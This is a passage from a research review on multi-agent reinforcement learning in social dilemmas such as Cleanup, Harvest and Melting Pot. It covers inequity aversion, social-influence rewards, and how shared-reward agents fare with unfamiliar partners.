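where each R is a return, meaning the discounted sum of rewards still to come, and s is the weight on the agent's own. When ρ is 1, this is a plain weighted sum. As ρ falls, the smaller of the two returns counts for more, so an unequal split is worth less than an equal one with the same total. Because it uses future returns, it also avoids relying on a fading record of past earnings.

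Their main comparison used two agents in a harder Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, both agents ended up cleaning in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity aversion. Collective return was 0.31 per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity aversion, 0.18 for shared reward and 0.12 for selfish agents. The difference was smaller with a reliable beam, where both agents cleaned in six runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

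In Harvest, the new method reached 0.72 and inequity aversion 0.43, below the selfish agents' 0.49. This comparison is weak evidence because it used only one random seed for each method. It also used groups of two, which give inequity aversion fewer chances to work than the groups of five in which Hughes and colleagues found it useful. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that inequity aversion's success in the 2018 version of Harvest carries over to other group sizes and learning algorithms.

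Wei and colleagues didn't test unshaped partners either. They used the same method for every agent in a group and left mixed populations to future work. They report that their agents tend not to punish free riders, so a mixed group would probably lack the enforcement that made one envious agent sufficient in Harvest.

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives some idea of what to expect. With the Cleanup settings, cooperating with a defector is worth 0.84 to the agent and defecting is worth 1, so it defects. Against a cooperator, it cooperates. This makes it a conditional cooperator, but only narrowly. With the same s, any ρ above about 0.22 would make it cooperate with a defector too. In Harvest, Wei and colleagues used ρ = 0.6. At that value, cooperating with a defector is worth about 2.8, so the agent would cooperate and receive a game payoff of 0 while its partner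 received 5.

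## What does a reward for social influence teach, and who ends up cooperating?

An inequity-averse agent needs to observe every other agent's reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a bonus that requires only the other agents' actions. An agent receives it when its action changes what another agent does. With this bonus, groups of five earned more than selfish groups in both Cleanup and Harvest. But the bonus rewards any change in a partner's behavior, helpful or not, and in the case the paper describes most fully, the agent with the bonus seems to have left the cleaning to others.

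### How the bonus works

An agent k with this bonus learns from

rₖ = α · eₖ + β · cₖ

where e is the extrinsic reward, c is the influence bonus, and the designer chooses the two weights. (Inequity aversion uses the same letters for envy and guilt, but the weights are unrelated.)

To calculate c, the algorithm starts with the action that k just took and the probabilities with which a partner j will now choose each of its own actions. It then replaces k's action with others that k could have taken and works out j's probabilities after each one. Averaging these, weighted by how likely k was to take each action, gives j's average behavior, which is how j would act without taking k's move into account. The bonus is the gap between j's actual and average behavior, added up over all the partners:

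cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here a is an action, sⱼ is what j observes, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each of j's actions, it takes the logarithm of the actual probability divided by the average one, multiplies this by the actual probability, and adds up the results. If k's move makes no difference to j, the divergence is zero.

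Suppose k is near the orchard and can walk towards the apples or stand still. Its partner j is at the river and can head for the orchard or keep cleaning. j heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if k walks and 0.1 if k stands still. If k walks half the time, j's average probability of heading for the orchard is 0.5, so k's bonus for walking is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

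| How often k walks | j's average probability of heading for the orchard | Bonus for walking | Bonus for standing still | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| One time in ten | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Always | 0.90 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the second row, the rare move earns about 50 times as much as the common one, so k has a reason to make it more often. In the third row, j would react to a change as strongly as before, but k always makes the same move, so k's bonus is zero. Similarly, an agent that always cleaned would get no influence bonus for cleaning.

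The last column is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, or how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Jaques and colleagues prove that the bonus equals this quantity on average. They train agents on the bonus for each action so that an agent can learn which of its actions influenced the other agent.

The bonus can be substantial next to the game's own reward. In one experiment, the best weight β for the bonus was 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest. If the game's own reward has a weight of 1, influencing one partner by 0.37 is worth about a quarter of an apple in Cleanup and nine-tenths of an apple in Harvest.

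The influence reward also covers only what partners do in the same step or the next one. If k cleans the river and j eats the resulting apple 50 steps later, k gets no influence bonus for making that apple possible. Any increase in cleaning must therefore be an indirect effect of the reward.

### Three versions of the experiment

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the bonus, all with five agents and the A3C learning algorithm. For each version, they searched over many settings and reported the best one, averaged over five random seeds. This can make any method look better than it is, and it may help the influence agents more, since they had extra settings to tune. However, the influence agents still did better when the researchers averaged over the five best settings.

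The table gives the final collective return. The inequity aversion scores are the ones that Jaques and colleagues quote from Hughes and colleagues.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned model of others | 392 | 588 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |

Jaques and colleagues emphasize that influence agents beat the earlier inequity aversion scores without seeing anyone's rewards. But no single version did so in both games, and the version that did best in Cleanup came last of the three in Harvest.

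In the basic version, the algorithm takes the partners' action probabilities directly from their policies, which requires centralized training. The influencers move first at each step, and the other agents see those moves before choosing their own. Seeing other agents' actions might help by itself, so Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that could see them but got no bonus. These agents did better than ordinary selfish agents, and adding the bonus eventually raised the collective return significantly further.

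The next version lets the agents send messages. At each step, every agent sends one symbol from a small set, and the others receive it at the following step. Each agent has one policy for its actions and another for its messages. The action policy learns only from the game's reward, and only the message policy receives the influence bonus. For most of training, these agents earned significantly more in both games than agents with the same channel whose message policy learned from the game's reward alone.

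In Cleanup, the message policy worked best with no extrinsic reward (α = 0). The agents' actions still depended on that reward, so they did not learn to cooperate without it. The message policy could do without it because the listeners were already rewarded for collecting apples, so the messages that changed their behavior were probably the ones that helped them get apples.

The final version removes the centralized training. Each agent learns a model that predicts the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the map. It then uses this model to estimate how they would have responded if it had acted differently. These estimates are less reliable for agents it can't see, so it gets the bonus only for influencing those it can. Jaques and colleagues note that this may encourage agents to stay close together. As a control, they trained agents that learned the same predictive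 model but got no bonus for influence. These agents did better than the selfish ones, and agents that also got the bonus did better still.

### Who had the bonus, and who did the work?

Only the Harvest result comes from a group in which unshaped partners learned alongside shaped agents. Three agents in that group got the bonus for influencing others, and two got no bonus. The best Cleanup setting had one influencer, but its four partners also received the influence reward. The main text describes the basic version as a mixed group in which only some agents get the bonus, but the supplement reports that Jaques and colleagues also tried giving it to the agents being influenced, which sometimes helped.

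That group earned a collective return more than twice that of an all-selfish group, even though two of its members were selfish learners. Unlike the lone envious agent in Harvest, which changed its partners' incentives by fining them, an influencer can change a partner's behavior just by making its own movements more informative. The paper doesn't give separate returns for the influencers and their two partners, though, so the shaped agents may have earned less than the unshaped ones.

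The message experiment offers another kind of evidence about unshaped behavior. Every agent received the bonus, but not for anything it did on the map. Each agent learned when to clean, pick or fire its beam only from the game's own reward. The higher return therefore came from better information, and the agents didn't have to directly value what others earned.

A video of one of the high-scoring Cleanup groups suggests how the basic version works. The other agents kept moving around while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only to go after an apple, so its movements became a signal. When it set off towards an apple that another agent couldn't see, that agent could infer that one was there. When it stayed still, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance bees use to tell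 each other where food is.

If their description is literally accurate, the influencer had no time to clean. It ate apples that others' work had made possible and, in return, saved them some wasted trips to the orchard. It may have lost a few apples to the agents it alerted, but it gave up very little by standing still. This behavior helped the group, but it was a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the orchard to clean, which the influenced agents did. This is only one example, so other influencers may have behaved differently.

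In their supplement, Jaques and colleagues account for equality by multiplying the collective return by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises with inequality. The influence agents still scored highest. By contrast, when the researchers trained agents on their own reward plus a share of everyone else's, every Cleanup group with a collective return above 20 included at least one agent that earned nothing or less. Rewarding influence may therefore spread earnings more evenly than rewarding agents directly for what others earn. But the combined score can be high simply because the total is high, and it doesn't show which agents earned less.

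They also excluded any Harvest run in which an agent never learned to pick apples. This seems reasonable, because one fewer picker raises the collective return even if the others show no restraint.

### Is this cooperation or coordination?

Two agents coordinate when their actions fit together. Cooperation in a social dilemma also requires an agent to give up something it could have gained by defecting. The influence bonus rewards only the dependence between the agents' actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that the bonus doesn't depend on whether the influence benefits either the agent or its target.

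A reward for influence can lead an agent to defect even when always cooperating would earn both players more. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the partner sees the agent's move before choosing its own, as in the basic experiment, and always copies it. If the agent always cooperates, both players earn 3, but the influence bonus is zero because the partner's move never varies. With α = β = 1, the agent's best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time and defect the rest. The defections lower both players' earnings, but they produce an influence bonus because the partner's moves now vary with the agent's.

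A partner that always does the opposite of the agent would give it the same bonus as a partner that copies it, even though doing the opposite means one of the two players is exploited in every round. If the partner always defects, the agent gets no bonus whether it cooperates or defects, so if it is still learning, it will defect too. That makes it harder to exploit than an agent whose own reward includes a large share of its partner's.

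In an additional experiment by Jaques and colleagues, one agent is trapped in a box, and another can either open the box or go straight to eating apples. A selfish agent never opened it, but an agent with the influence bonus did so in 88% of episodes. The apples never run out, so an agent that opens the box loses only the time it takes to do so. The most influential action available was also a helpful one, so the agent didn't have to choose between influencing its partner and helping it. The experiment shows that the bonus works as intended, but it is weaker evidence of altruism than it may appear.

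Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence another in an uncooperative way, and that the result may depend on the game and on how the two rewards are weighted. They argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener can ignore them, and its actions are trained only on the game's own reward. The listener should therefore learn to respond only when a message helps it earn more.

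Some of their evidence fits this argument. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners responded to messages only occasionally. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the settings varied too, so the correlation could partly be due to agents that had learned the game better also being better at using messages.

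Even if the messages helped the listeners, they may not have helped the group. A message that reveals the last apples in a patch is useful to a listener in Harvest, but if the listener eats them, everyone loses the patch. A message can also act as a threat. If a certain symbol usually comes just before the sender fires its fining beam, a listener benefits from moving away when it receives that symbol. The message contains useful information and the listener responds out of self-interest, but the sender has used it to drive off a competitor. The experiments show no sign of this, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

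The argument also depends on the listener learning from experience. Jaques and colleagues point out that a sender gains nothing by lying when the same agents meet repeatedly, because listeners would stop paying attention, but that this might not hold in one-off encounters. The argument would also fail if the listener's policy were frozen, because a listener that had learned to trust a symbol would keep trusting it even if a new partner used it to mislead.

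### Reproductions and later versions

Independent researchers have had much less success with the influence bonus. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five agents, all with the bonus, using a more recent learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In Cleanup, these agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. They did about as well as agents with a curiosity bonus, which rewards reaching situations the agent can't yet predict and has nothing to do with other agents. In Harvest, the influence bonus made no substantial difference.

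If curiosity works as well as influence, the bonus may help partly by making agents explore more, and its social content may matter less. But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps, while *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) reports that the original Cleanup agents took about 300 million to reach a score of 200. The weak result shows that influence doesn't produce cooperation quickly, but it doesn't contradict what Jaques and colleagues found after much longer training.

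The influence bonus is related to empowerment, a family of rewards for affecting the world. Heemskerk (2020) combined empowerment with curiosity in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Experiments in Cleanup and Harvest with PPO gave no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome. However, Heemskerk didn't tune the settings, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest, so it would have been hard for any bonus to show a benefit there.

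The most direct challenge comes from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which found that, across five random seeds, influence agents hardly improved the collective return in Coins or Cleanup. Its version of Cleanup was harder in one respect, because agents had to walk to each piece of waste instead of cleaning it from a distance with a beam. It also had four agents on a small map, which would change how much an agent could learn by watching the others. Influence was only a baseline in this study, and researchers often tune baselines less carefully than their own methods. Still, together with the other weak results, the result suggests that the large gains of 2018 depend on the original set-up or on very long training.

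Later designs have mostly tried to specify what the influence should achieve. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, encourage an agent to bring its teammates closer to their own targets, not merely to change their behavior. They combined this with a bonus for exploration and compared it with the original influence reward on two tasks. When two agents had to push a heavy box together, the new method scored 147 on average, against 87 for the original. When both agents had to get into the same room, they succeeded 68% of the time with the new method and 25% with the original. Neither agent gains by letting the other down in these tasks, so the improvement may not carry over to a social dilemma.

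*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) has agents reward one another for influence that leads them to unfamiliar situations, in order to improve exploration rather than cooperation between agents with conflicting interests. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* has each agent maximize control over future states instead of influence over others. Whether an agent behaves selfishly or altruistically depends on whose control the designer tells it to maximize. The designer therefore sets the social preference explicitly, whereas under the original influence bonus it depends on the game and the partners.

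None of this work appears to have tested influence-trained agents in ways that would separate skill from the effect of the bonus. Jaques and colleagues gradually increased the weight of the bonus during training but didn't then reduce it to see whether the behavior would last. Kong and colleagues paired agents with selfish learners in Cleanup, but only agents using their own method and agents trained on the group's reward. Nobody seems to have tested frozen influence agents with partners they didn't train with, either.

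Cooperating with strangers would probably be especially hard for agents trained with the message version. The symbols have no meaning outside the group that learned them, so a newcomer would have no reason to respond to a message and could not send one the others understood. The influencer in the Cleanup video might do better, because walking only towards apples is easier to interpret than an arbitrary symbol. But a partner that had never learned to watch other agents would miss that signal too.

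## What happens when agents trained on shared reward meet partners trained differently?

Agents trained on shared reward often do well with the group they trained in but lose most of that advantage among strangers. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a suite of games for testing how trained agents fare with co-players they have never met. In an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained on shared reward earned nearly three times as much as selfish agents in training, but slightly less than selfish agents once two of the eight players were unfamiliar defectors. Leibo and colleagues attribute the loss to training that contained only cooperators. That is probably part of the reason, but the same agents also did badly among strangers who cooperated.

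### How Melting Pot tests agents

Researchers can train a group of agents in a Melting Pot game however they like. They then freeze the agents' policies and place some of the agents in test scenarios with unfamiliar bots. The tested agents outnumber the bots in some scenarios, while in others a few join a larger group of bots. The score, called the focal return, counts only the tested agents' rewards. The 2021 version had 21 games and about 85 scenarios.

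Most games also have a scenario with no bots, where copies of a single trained policy control every player. A group that relies on a fixed division of labor does badly here. In Cleanup, for instance, seven copies of an agent that only cleans would eat no apples.

Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms: A3C; V-MPO, a newer general-purpose algorithm; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. They trained a selfish version of each, which learned from its own extrinsic reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward.

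For comparison, Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiters", selfish A3C agents that learned inside the test scenario. An exploiter's score is a rough estimate of what an agent could earn there if it knew the bots in advance. The score of an agent that acts at random is a rough lower limit.

Each version had only one training run per game, so small differences could be due to chance. A result is more convincing when it holds for all three algorithms.

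### From the training group to strangers

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players walk around a map and pick up tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a round of the dilemma, and the mix of tokens each one holds determines its move. A lone defector earns 4, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each and a lone cooperator earns 0. If a player's share of cooperate tokens is *p* and its partner's is *q*, the player earns

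1 + 3*q* − *p*

A player that cooperates therefore forgoes up to 1 point and gives its partner up to 3. The player that earns less then leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If both players earn the same, the one hit by the beam leaves.

According to Leibo and colleagues, an episode typically has about four rounds of encounters. If seven of the eight players leave in each round, there are 28 encounters, and each player would average 7 points under constant defection and 21 under constant cooperation. Selfish A3C agents scored 7.1 in training and prosocial ones 20.0, so the selfish group had probably learned to defect almost all the time and the prosocial group to cooperate.

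With two defectors among the eight players, the prosocial agents' score fell to 6.3, while selfish agents earned 7.4. The rule about leaving helps explain how two players could lower the score so much. A defector earns more than any cooperator it meets, so it stays in the game, keeps its tokens and can go on to the next cooperator.

The table compares this game with two others. In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, two stag hunters earn 4 each, a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter always earns 2. Commons Harvest: Open is a 16-player version of Harvest whose hostile visitors fire often and harvest too much. Each cell gives the selfish score, then the prosocial score.

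| Game and co-players | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training group | 7.1 / 20.0 | 7.1 / 22.8 | 7.3 / 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors | 7.4 / 6.3 | 7.3 / 6.6 | 7.0 / 6.2 |
| Stag Hunt, training group | 29.8 / 26.0 | 29.5 / 41.6 | 26.8 / 25.4 |
| Stag Hunt, seven hare hunters | 28.6 / 6.6 | 26.4 / 2.4 | 20.8 / 3.7 |
| Open Harvest, training group | 16.1 / 51.2 | 16.2 / 64.0 | 16.3 / 65.7 |
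| Open Harvest, two hostile visitors | 16.1 / 16.4 | 16.1 / 23.7 | 16.2 / 24.5 |
| Open Harvest, six hostile visitors | 16.7 / 5.5 | 16.7 / 10.4 | 15.9 / 13.4 |

Under all three algorithms, selfish agents did better than prosocial ones with defectors, hare hunters and six hostile visitors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prosocial agents scored only about a point lower. The gap was much larger in the Stag Hunt, where selfish agents kept most of their training score and prosocial agents lost most of theirs.

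In open Harvest, prosocial agents earned at least as much as selfish ones when two hostile visitors were present, and fell behind only with six. Selfish agents earned about 16 points whoever the visitors were, because they stripped the orchard themselves. Agents acting at random earned 30.0 points without visitors, nearly twice as much as the trained selfish groups.

### Clean Up and the gains to other players

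Prosocial agents usually did better than selfish ones in Clean Up, Melting Pot's seven-player version of Cleanup. Selfish groups scored 0.0 in training with all three algorithms. Leibo and colleagues report that only the prosocial versions learned policies significantly better than acting at random.

| Clean Up co-players | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training group | 0.0 / 36.9 | 0.0 / 72.8 | 0.0 / 188.6 |
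| Three free riders | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 18.7 | 0.0 / 28.4 |
| Four bots that mostly clean | 91.5 / 380.3 | 330.6 / 290.7 | 280.5 / 354.5 |
| Copies of one policy | 0.0 / 20.9 | 0.0 / 16.7 | 0.9 / 13.5 |

In Clean Up, the prosocial agents lost most of their training score when they played with free riders, as they did with defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But they still scored higher than selfish agents, because nobody cleans the river in a group of four selfish agents and three free riders. Even the exploiter, which trained with these free riders, scored 0.0. Mutual defection yields some reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma but none in Clean Up, so whether exploited cooperators fall behind selfish agents depends partly on what selfish agents can earn from each other.

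The row with four cleaning bots shows that selfish agents could also be badly prepared for unfamiliar partners. The best response to these bots is to eat apples, yet selfish A3C agents earned less than a quarter of what prosocial ones did. The selfish agents had trained beside a river that nobody cleaned, so they probably had little chance to learn how to collect apples.

Leibo and colleagues also measured what the bots earned, leaving out purely competitive games and scenarios in which the tested agents outnumbered the bots. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken in the Matrix, the bots' average return rose a great deal, but their returns became slightly less equal, probably because not every bot could find a prosocial agent to exploit.

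The focal return leaves out these gains and also counts exploitation as success. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a single tested agent joins seven bots that almost always cooperate and, according to the scenario's description, should exploit them. Selfish A3C agents earned 30.9 there, which is a good result for the tested agent but isn't evidence that they cooperate well. Melting Pot contains several scenarios like this, so selfish agents' higher average score across the suite partly reflects how many easily exploited bots its designers included.

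### Does exploitation explain the losses?

Leibo and colleagues describe the prosocial agents' losses as overfitting, because the agents learned only cooperative strategies in training and defectors could exploit them at test time. The best support comes from a Prisoner's Dilemma scenario in which four tested agents join four bots that had trained alongside cooperators and defectors. The bots were trained on the game's own reward, and they look for partners that have been collecting cooperate tokens. Prosocial agents earned between 3.2 and 3.4 with these bots, while selfish agents earned between 7.4 and 8.2.

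The explanation fits the Stag Hunt less well. A hare hunter earns 2 from an encounter whatever its partner does, so it gains no extra points by meeting a stag hunter, although it does get to stay in the game. The prosocial agents' main mistake was continuing to hunt stag when nobody would join them.

Prosocial agents also did worse in scenarios where the strangers cooperated or had no way to defect. Each cell again gives the selfish score first.

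| Game and co-players | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, seven cooperators | 30.9 / 5.7 | 28.2 / 5.5 | 21.3 / 6.0 |
| Stag Hunt, seven stag hunters | 34.2 / 20.9 | 34.1 / 16.4 | 29.8 / 18.1 |
| Pure Coordination, seven bots with the same color | 2.7 / 0.8 | 1.1 / 0.8 | 1.8 / 1.1 |

The selfish agents predictably led in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since they could exploit the cooperators. But the prosocial agents' score also fell, from about 20 in their training group to less than 6 in a group of cooperative strangers. Fixed roles can't explain this drop, because groups of copies of one prosocial A3C policy still scored 19.1.

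Pure Coordination is a useful check because it has no conflict over payoffs. Two players earn 1 each if they have collected the same color and 0 if they haven't. Melting Pot has a scenario for each of three colors, in which one tested agent joins seven bots that all collect that color. For each of three algorithms, the prosocial version did worse in all three scenarios.

A likely reason is that shared reward makes an agent indifferent to which player earns the points. When two prosocial agents meet, one has to leave, but the group's average is about the same whichever one leaves. An agent playing with unfamiliar partners is scored only on its own points, so it matters whether that agent stays in the game.

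In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pure cooperator can lose its place even to a partner that mostly cooperates. If 90% of the partner's tokens are cooperate tokens, the partner earns 3.1 and the pure cooperator 2.7, so the cooperator has to leave. In Pure Coordination the payoffs are always tied, so whoever fires first stays. Selfish agents, unlike prosocial ones, have a reason to learn to fire first.

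The scores are consistent with this. An encounter yields at most 4 points, so selfish A3C agents must have averaged at least 7.7 encounters per episode among the seven cooperators. Prosocial agents scored 5.7, equivalent to about two encounters at 3 points each. This explanation is an inference from the rules and the scores. Counting how often each agent had to leave would test it directly.

If it is right, training with a wider range of partners would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a prosocial agent trains alongside defectors and its reward still includes what they earn. In the Stag Hunt, it can learn to hunt hare with a hare hunter, because that raises the pair's total from 2 to 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, shared reward favors cooperating even with a defector, so the agent would learn to let defectors exploit it, however many it had met.

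### Lazy agents and failed learning

Shared reward can also make it harder for agents to learn. An agent in a group of eight is rewarded whenever any member earns something, and most of that reward has nothing to do with what the agent just did. Working out which of its actions helped is called the credit assignment problem. An agent can also receive a good reward while contributing nothing, so it may never learn to contribute. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

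In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, prosocial agents, which were trained on shared reward, scored well below selfish ones. Players in this game produce food by keeping two chemical cycles running, and their interests mostly coincide. Selfish agents scored 237.9 against 5.1 for prosocial agents with OPRE, 82.3 against 49.1 with A3C, and 185.6 against 73.7 with V-MPO. These scores come from the training groups, so unfamiliar partners could not have caused the difference.

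A similar gap appeared in Commons Harvest: Closed, where the apples are in rooms that one player can defend. A selfish agent that controls a room has its own reason not to overpick. Selfish groups scored between 50.6 and 99.4 in training, and prosocial groups between 16.8 and 27.6. Leibo and colleagues found that prosocial agents did worse overall, but that result includes games like these, so exploitation by strangers doesn't fully explain it.

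Poor learning may also have contributed to the A3C result in the Stag Hunt, where the prosocial group was already slightly behind in training. But it can't be the main reason, because prosocial OPRE agents had by far the best training score in that game, 41.6, yet earned only 2.4 among hare hunters and 16.4 among stag hunters.

In Clean Up, a prosocial group can do well even if some of its members never clean. The prosocial V-MPO group scored 188.6 in training, but groups of copies of one of its policies averaged 13.5, so the group had probably come to depend on a few cleaners. Some of its loss in the scenario with free riders could therefore come from missing cleaners rather than from the free riders, because Melting Pot draws the tested agents at random and can pick the same one more than once. If two of the seven agents did all the cleaning, four random draws would include neither of them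 about 26% of the time.

Giving agents only a partial share in others' rewards can reduce these problems. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SocialJax*, using nine games adapted mainly from Melting Pot and rewritten to run much faster. They varied how much an agent's training reward rose when another agent earned a point, compared with when it earned the point itself. The table gives the mean return for each setting.

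| Weight on another agent's point | Clean Up | Open Harvest | Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0 | 67 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 | 299 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 | 342 |
| 1 (shared reward) | 970 | 420 | 505 |

In Clean Up, agents did best when they valued another agent's point half as much as their own. Returns at that setting varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 340, but the mean was nearly twice that under full sharing. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes it easier for agents to learn which actions paid off.

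Full sharing worked best in open Harvest and in Gift Refinement, where tokens triple when one player gives them to another. In those games, the temptation to take apples or keep tokens seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of assigning credit. The best weight therefore depends on the game, even without partners who were trained differently.

### What kind of strangers were the bots?

Leibo and colleagues trained many of Melting Pot's bots with special rewards, rather than as ordinary selfish learners, so that they would behave in a particular way, such as always defecting or mostly cleaning. For more complicated behavior, they trained a bot to pursue several goals and wrote a short program that switched between them. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning.

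These bots are unshaped partners in the sense that they didn't train on shared reward, but many had their own intrinsic rewards. A bot trained to defect may keep defecting even when an agent maximizing its own return would stop. So Melting Pot shows how prosocial agents respond to certain kinds of behavior, but doesn't directly show what would happen if they met typical selfish learners.

The bots in Commons Harvest: Partnership are an extreme case. The apples are in rooms with two entrances, so it takes two players to defend a room. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn to trust a partner to guard the other entrance, so they trained "good partner" bots with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Each bot learned to guard one entrance and eat only from its own side.

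Four prosocial agents that joined twelve of these good partners earned 0.9 with A3C, 3.6 with OPRE and 4.6 with V-MPO, while selfish agents earned 17.3, 17.5 and 35.1. When the twelve bots were hostile instead, prosocial agents earned 21.8, 45.9 and 52.6, and selfish agents earned 71.6, 71.5 and 102.4. The selfish agents' lead in points was larger among the hostile bots, but prosocial agents earned 30% to 64% as much as selfish ones there, compared with 5% to 21% among the good partners. One possible reason prosocial agents earned less among the supposedly good partners is that bots trained to guard a room are good at keeping visitors out. An agent has to get into a room and claim a place there before it can benefit from their cooperation, and shared reward may not have taught it to do that.

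### Later results

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and trained each version three times instead of once. Prosocial agents still did worse overall, but they were again the only ones that learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. They now also had the best average scores in the matrix versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and in the open and partnership versions of Harvest. In 2021, selfish agents had been ahead in most scenarios of both matrix games.

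Better training may explain some of this change. Agapiou and colleagues added PopArt to OPRE and to A3C, which they renamed ACB. PopArt rescales an agent's learning signal so that the same settings work in games with very different scores. ACB rose from last to first among the three algorithms, and Agapiou and colleagues think PopArt was the main reason.

However, V-MPO already had PopArt in 2021, and its prosocial version still earned only 3.7 among hare hunters. The new release also changed the scenarios, the training hardware and other settings, so it's hard to say what caused the reversal. The reversal is also in averages across all the scenarios of a game, so prosocial agents could have the best average and still do badly in the scenarios with defectors.

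The averages also depend on how scores are scaled. Melting Pot gives the worst agent in each scenario a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, although Agapiou and colleagues found that none had learned to cooperate. Exploiters can also be a poor upper limit because they are selfish, so they fail in scenarios where the tested agents have to cooperate with each other.

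In 2023, researchers entered agents in a contest based on the suite. *Melting Pot Contest* (2024) describes the contest's aim as testing how well agents adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses the results to estimate separate abilities related to cooperation, accounting for what each scenario demands. This could help distinguish agents that cooperate well from those that score well by exploiting cooperative bots. But contest entries can differ in many ways besides their reward, so their scores don't isolate the effect of training on shared reward. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest for agents based on language models.

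Some researchers use the Melting Pot games without testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained agents on the sum of everyone's rewards in four of the games and deliberately left out the test scenarios. Its agents did much better than a standard PPO baseline, but they were tested only with the partners they had trained with.

Guo and colleagues came closer to testing prosocial agents with ordinary selfish learners. They mixed cooperators from groups trained on shared reward with defectors from groups in which each agent had trained on its own reward. They varied the proportions and averaged the agents' returns over 30 episodes. In open Harvest, a single defector severely reduced the other agents' returns. The cooperators had learned to leave plenty of apples in each patch so that more would grow, and the defector took the last apples.

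In the version with closed rooms, a lone defector couldn't do serious damage, because after stripping one room it still had to find the entrance to the other. In Clean Up, at least three agents had to cooperate before any apples grew, and once enough agents were cleaning, another agent could earn more by defecting.

In Coins and all three versions of Harvest, an agent did better by defecting if some of its co-players defected, but better by cooperating if all of them cooperated. For these particular policies, the games therefore resembled a Stag Hunt more than a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the defectors had trained only with other selfish agents, so they never had a chance to learn to exploit a cooperative group. A defector that trained against these cooperators, as Melting Pot's exploiters train against the bots, might earn more by defecting even when everyone else cooperates.

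## Does cooperation last when the shaping is switched off?

Whether cooperation outlasts an added reward depends on whether the agents are still learning and, if they are, on whether the game's own payoffs favor cooperation. The payoffs of a Stag Hunt can sustain cooperation, while those of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma erode it. There is little direct evidence, because Hughes, Jaques and their colleagues kept the added reward until the end of training.

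### What removing the reward can mean

Removing the shared reward doesn't by itself change a frozen policy, so its removal can't explain why the prosocial agents in Melting Pot's test scenarios scored lower among strangers.

Some frozen agents depend on the reward indirectly because their policies use information that comes with it. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a running total of the others' earnings. If a designer removes that total along with the penalty, the policy receives inputs unlike any it had in training, and its behavior could change unpredictably. Removing a message channel could have the same effect on agents that rely on it.

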